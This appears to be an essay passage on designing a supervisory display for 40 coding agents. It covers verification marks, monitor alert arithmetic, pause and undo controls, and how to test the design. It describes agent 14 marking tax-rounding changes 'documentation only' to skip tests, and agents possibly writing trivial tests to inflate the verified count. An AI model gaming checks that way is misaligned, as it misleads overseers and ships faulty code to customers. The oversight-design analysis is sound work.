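The release is ahead of schedule according to the agents' reports, which show 3.2 tasks completed an hour when only 2.7 an hour are needed to finish on time. It is well behind if only verified tasks count, because the rate is then 2.2 an hour and 3.9 are needed. A single progress bar could show only one of these measures, so the display marks each task according to the evidence that it is complete.

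| Mark | What the display requires |
|---|---|
| Reported | A message from the agent |
| Verified | A passing result for the current version of the code, plus a reviewer's acceptance if the task needs one |
| Stale | A passing result for an earlier version, with the time of the change that overtook it |
| Failed | A failing result for the current version |
| No data | No signal for longer than expected, with the time of the last one |

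Five of the 22 unverified tasks had passed that morning. The display marked them stale when an agent changed the currency module, which all five use. Without that mark, they would still look finished, and a customer might discover a problem before the team did.

Missing data needs its own visible mark because people easily overlook an absence. In *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, Fuchs, Borst and colleagues tested a map that shaded the ground a group of drones would cover. If a drone did not have enough battery to finish its route, the map left a hole in the shading and drew the unreachable part of the route in red. The red line turned out to be the stronger signal, although the designers had expected people to find the problem from the hole.

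Three of the 40 coding agents have sent nothing for ten minutes. Their places on the screen should show grey stripes and the time of the last signal, instead of going blank or keeping their old colour. If the test server stops sending data, the funnel should read "no data since 1:40 p.m.", because a zero would look like the server was running but had checked nothing.

A verified task can still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, code with a hidden defect passed its checks. Clicking the mark should therefore show how the task was verified, for example "14 tests passed, no human reader".

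### From a group to one agent's evidence

The second screen shows the fleet in five groups: payments (nine agents), reports (eight), data import (seven), the mobile app (eight) and deployment (eight). Lines between tasks show which ones depend on others. *ParallelPilot* lets a task proceed once somebody has reviewed and confirmed its prerequisites, without waiting for unrelated work, and the same rule suits this release. Eleven tasks are waiting for the currency module, so the engineer reviews it before any task that nothing depends on.

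Clicking "10 missing" on the overview highlights the tasks those 10 changes belong to. The tasks are all in the payments group, and version control shows that agent 14 made the changes.

The display should make clear which agent each mark belongs to. In the drone study, the participants' main complaint was that every route used the same colours, so they couldn't tell which drone a marked point belonged to. An early air traffic control display by van Paassen and colleagues caused a similar problem. It drew the options for the selected aircraft in a separate part of the screen, and controllers sometimes lost track of which aircraft they had selected. Drawing the options on the map worked better. The release display should therefore use colour only for a task's state, print the agent's number beside it, and open the evidence next to the agent's place in the group.

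The third screen shows that evidence. It starts with what the task required, the result of each check and the assumptions the agent made. Each item links to the log and is labeled with its source, such as "from the test server" or "from the agent", so the supervisor can tell the sources apart. Cohoon (2026), on a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory design blog, passes on the usability expert Jakob Nielsen's advice to give people the best representation for judging an AI's output, which may not be the output itself. For a new invoice layout, that might be pictures of the old and new invoices side by side, and for a tax rule, a table of amounts and the tax on each.

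The most useful evidence about agent 14 is the label on its changes. The agent marked all ten as "documentation only", which lets a change skip the tests, but the changes alter how the program rounds tax. The screen can't show whether the agent misunderstood the label or was avoiding the tests, but it does show what happened, which is enough for the engineer to act on.

### Twenty-five alerts an hour

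An agent can use a valid password to delete a customer's records without upsetting any of the balances. To catch actions like that, the design needs a monitor that checks every action and raises an alert when it finds one.

Suppose 1 action in 2,000 is harmful. The fleet's 2,400 actions an hour then include 1.2 harmful ones on average. If the monitor catches 90% of them, it raises 1.08 true alerts an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of the roughly 2,399 harmless actions, it raises 24 false alerts an hour. The engineer gets about 25 alerts an hour, and 1 in 23 of them is real.

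These rates are invented but plausible. Anthropic's automatic check missed 11% of dangerous commands in one test, and an earlier version blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in another. With those two error rates, about 1 alert in 10 would be real. That share falls as agents improve. If only 1 action in 20,000 is harmful, a monitor with the invented rates still raises 24 false alerts an hour, and only about 1 alert in 220 is real.

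Many false alerts share a cause. For instance, several agents may start using a new build tool that the monitor doesn't recognise. If the 24 false alerts come from six such causes, grouping them by cause reduces them to six entries. The other remedy is to run a second, slower check on everything the first check flags. The table assumes that the second check clears 90% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, and that the engineer needs three minutes for each entry.

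| Arrangement | False entries an hour | True entries an hour | Share that is real | Engineer's time per hour | Harmful actions missed in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 24.0 | 1.08 | 1 in 23 | 75 min | 5 |
| Grouping by cause | 6.0 | 1.08 | 1 in 7 | 21 min | 5 |
| Grouping that buries one true alert in five | 6.0 | 0.86 | 1 in 8 | 21 min | 13 |
| Second check | 2.4 | 0.97 | 1 in 3.5 | 10 min | 9 |
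| Second check that clears only half the false alerts | 12.0 | 0.97 | 1 in 13 | 39 min | 9 |

The monitor alone is unusable, because an hour of alerts takes 75 minutes to read. Grouping alerts is the better remedy if it works perfectly, because no alerts are lost. But if one true alert in five ends up in a group of false ones and the engineer dismisses the whole group, the number of harmful actions missed in the week rises from 5 to 13. The engineer couldn't tell this from the screen, because the number of entries hardly changes. Each group should therefore list what each action affected, so that one agent using the new build tool on the live database stands out from seven using it on test copies.

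The second check nearly doubles the misses, from 5 to 9 in the week, but it cuts the alerts to a number the engineer has time to read, which is probably a good trade. The last row shows why the second check should work differently from the first. Two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the benefit would disappear.

Ordinary spot checks can't measure how much the monitor misses. It leaves 2,375 actions unflagged each hour, and on average only 0.12 of them are harmful. An engineer who read 20 of them at random every hour would find a harmful one about once in 1,000 hours. Planting fake harmful actions, as in Anthropic's tester experiment, would measure the monitor's misses much faster.

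### The engineer's hour

Besides handling alerts, the engineer has to verify tasks. On Wednesday afternoon, 74 are still unverified, with 19 hours left. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 39 minutes of every hour. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and each of those waits for approval, the engineer also gets 19 prompts an hour. These would take about 11 minutes with the best of the prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. With another ten minutes for alerts after the second check, the total is 60 minutes, which leaves no time for questions, the overview or breaks.

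Under the 70% workload limit from the queue example, the engineer could be busy for at most 42 minutes an hour. To stay below that, the engineer could review a third of the tasks, such as those that handle money, and accept the rest if they pass their tests. Reviews would then take 13 minutes an hour, and the total workload would fall to 34 minutes. That leaves eight minutes, enough for two four-minute questions an hour from the whole fleet of 40.

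The display can't remove this limit, but showing it on Wednesday leaves time to find a second reviewer or drop some features.

### Five controls

A person who finds a problem needs a way to act on it. Schömbs and colleagues compared six popular systems for running teams of agents. All six let the user set a task, but the comparison lists a way to interrupt for only three, and it lists no control for undoing work or withdrawing access. The release display has five controls.

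| Control | Scope | Effect on dependent work | Can the engineer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | One agent, or every agent with the same question | Waiting tasks resume | Yes, but work built on the old answer needs redoing |
| Pause | One agent or a group, at the next safe step | Tasks that need the result wait; others continue | Yes, though the code may have changed in the meantime |
| Narrow access | One permission, for one agent, a group or the whole fleet | Steps that need the permission stop and ask | Yes, but the agent keeps anything it has already read |
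| Undo | Chosen changes | Work built on them becomes stale | Usually for code; an email or a payment stays sent |
| Stop a group | All agents in the group and any helpers they started | Everything that depends on the group waits | Only by restarting from the last saved point |

Before the engineer confirms any of these, the display lists the tasks it would affect. Agents work across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade, as Passi and Singh warn. A correction can also cascade. For example, undoing the ten would break six later changes that already rely on agent 14's new way of rounding tax.

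The order of the steps matters. The engineer first withdraws the payments group's permission to use the "documentation only" label, which the version-control server enforces immediately, whether or not the agents cooperate. Next, the engineer pauses agent 14 and the two agents whose work depends on its changes, then undoes the ten changes and the six built on them. The agents then receive an instruction explaining the rule and resume work. The engineer doesn't need to stop the whole payments group. Its agents maintain the currency module, so stopping them would hold up the 11 tasks waiting for that module.

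A pause takes time to work. van Paassen and colleagues found a similar problem with a display that showed pilots which headings would avoid other aircraft. The first version did not account for the time an aircraft takes to turn, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the danger zone could still be inside it after the turn. Later versions did. If nine agents each need two minutes to reach a safe step, they take about 18 more actions after the engineer presses the button. The display should show "pausing" and the number of agents still active until the server that runs them confirms that they have stopped. If one of those 18 actions could do serious damage, the engineer can narrow the agents' access instead, which takes effect faster.

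### Laws of nature and rules of work

The main objection to the whole design is that no law of nature makes an agent's work match its purpose. Wong (1997) made this point in *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* by comparing ambulance dispatch with a power station. An operator can trace a fault through a power station because the laws of nature connect its parts, whereas the outcome in a dispatch centre depends on what people decide.

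Wong drew an abstraction hierarchy for the centre, from its goal (ambulances at emergencies) through its priorities (dispatch within three minutes, with little disruption to other work) down to jobs, stations and vehicles. Wong found that it gave very little guidance when applied to a major incident. After a train derailment, the dispatcher needs to know which of 42 ambulances are free and how far away they are, rather than which part of the dispatch system is broken. Wong concluded that such work needs a map showing the units, what each one is doing, and the boundaries people have set, like the lines on a commander's map that troops must defend.

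Wong reasoned from one example and wondered whether the hierarchy had been drawn wrong. Still, Wong's argument applies to much of an engineer's day. If a shared login expires and 15 agents stop, the balances are little help. The engineer needs the second screen, which is essentially Wong's map. That screen should also show the boundaries, such as the files a group must not touch.

Amelink partly answers this by using the second level of the hierarchy for whatever principles organise the solution, which can be laws of nature, legal rules, algorithms or policies. In Amelink's example of sailboat racing, physics governs how fast the boat goes, but tactics depend on the racing rules, which are just as real to a crew that wants to win. Amelink also gave each control problem its own hierarchy and nested them, so that flying a drone sits inside navigating it, which sits inside its mission. A similar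 nesting for software would place an edit inside a task, the task inside a group, and the group inside the release.

But Amelink also concedes that the hierarchy only organizes the analyst's beliefs and can't show whether they are true. One could draw a good hierarchy for the invented world of a science-fiction story. The form is also loose enough to fit almost anything an analyst wants to include. The tidy table for the accounting release likewise can't show whether the beliefs behind it are true.

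The relations on the overview differ in how much the engineer can conclude from them. The queue and the bill are bookkeeping, so they have to add up regardless of what anyone intends. If they don't, a record is missing or an event was never recorded. The limits on access are rules, so their reliability depends on the judgment of the person who wrote them. No relation on the screen covers whether customers wanted the new invoice layout, so the engineer has to look at the invoice to judge that.

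Unlike water, agents can adapt to a measure. An agent that learns to get changes verified quickly might write trivial tests, and the funnel would look healthier as the code got worse. People do this too. Fuchs and colleagues limited how high the drones in their study could fly, because a higher drone covers more ground and the display didn't show the loss of image quality. Without the limit, they report, participants would have flown the drones as high as possible. For the release, this is a reason to show the number and kind of tests beside the verified count, and to change the spot checks from week to week.

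Other parties make the problem even harder. Van Paassen and colleagues describe air traffic as more "open" than DURESS, because other aircraft move at their own pace and a late response can be as bad as a wrong one. They designed for that, but they list work shared among parties with conflicting goals as a future challenge. Forty agents competing for one test server are a mild case of such conflict.

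Ecological design therefore helps supervisors find work that has gone outside the normal process, but it is poorly suited to judging the quality of the agents' work.

### Has anyone tested this?

No one appears to have published a test of an ecological display for language-model agents. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes such a display, with a four-level hierarchy that runs from the person's intent through the agent's planning and tools to its data and code. Agents would ask the person to approve their interpretation of each sub-goal before acting on it, and the display would show how certain the agents were and which options they had rejected. The paper reports no prototype or experiment. Its hierarchy also describes the agent's reasoning more than the work, so a display that took its data from the agent could look clear and consistent even when the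 agent was wrong. With 40 agents, asking the person to approve every sub-goal would again produce too many prompts.

The drone study is perhaps the closest evidence. Ten people each worked through five scenarios with four simulated drones surveying a Dutch town. Out of 40 runs, 8 failed, half of them through slips such as forgetting to upload a flight plan. The designers had meant one scenario to be unsolvable, but six people solved it by swapping the drones' places in the search pattern. This is good evidence that people could improvise with the display. However, the study had no second display for comparison, so they might have improvised as well without this one.

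The participants also fixed problems without looking for the cause. In the scenario that was meant to be unsolvable, only one noticed that the wind was stronger than usual. Fuchs and colleagues count this as a success, since the display didn't force people to reason more than the task required. For the release it would be a weakness, because an engineer who sent the ten missing changes back for testing without asking why they were missing would probably lose ten more the next day.

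A fair test would give every participant the same simulated fleet, alerts and controls, and change only the display:

- Cards for each agent and task, like those in *ParallelPilot*.
- The same cards, with the balances printed as numbers.
- The balances drawn as graphics, with links down to the groups and the evidence.

Comparing the first two would show whether the extra information helps, and comparing the last two whether drawing and linking it helps.

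The faults should include some that the monitor catches, some that only upset a balance, and some that the monitor misses and that upset no balance, such as a well-tested feature that nobody asked for. Someone other than the display's designers should choose them. If the reasoning here is right, the balances will help people spot faults that upset a balance, but not unrequested features. They could even make people worse at spotting those features, because everything else would look in order. The main measure should be the share of faults people deal with before damage occurs, rather than tasks completed per hour, which would reward skimming. The test should also measure how often people interrupt healthy work and how confident they are when they are wrong.

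If people catch 50% of the balance faults with one display and 70% with another, a study needs about 93 independent judgements per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each participant meets six such faults and the same person's results have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs twice as many judgements, which means 31 people per display, or 93 people across three displays. Six faults in a working day is far more than an engineer normally meets, so participants would be unusually alert. A later trial could correct for that by planting harmless faults in real projects.

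Amelink points out that even a clear result from comparing two displays wouldn't show whether the better one did well because of the analysis behind it or the talent of its designer. Separating these effects would require several design teams to work from the same analysis and several others to work without it, which would be expensive. A cheaper comparison would still be useful. If engineers catch as many faults with the printed numbers as with the graphics, a company can get most of the benefit by printing the results of a few subtractions.
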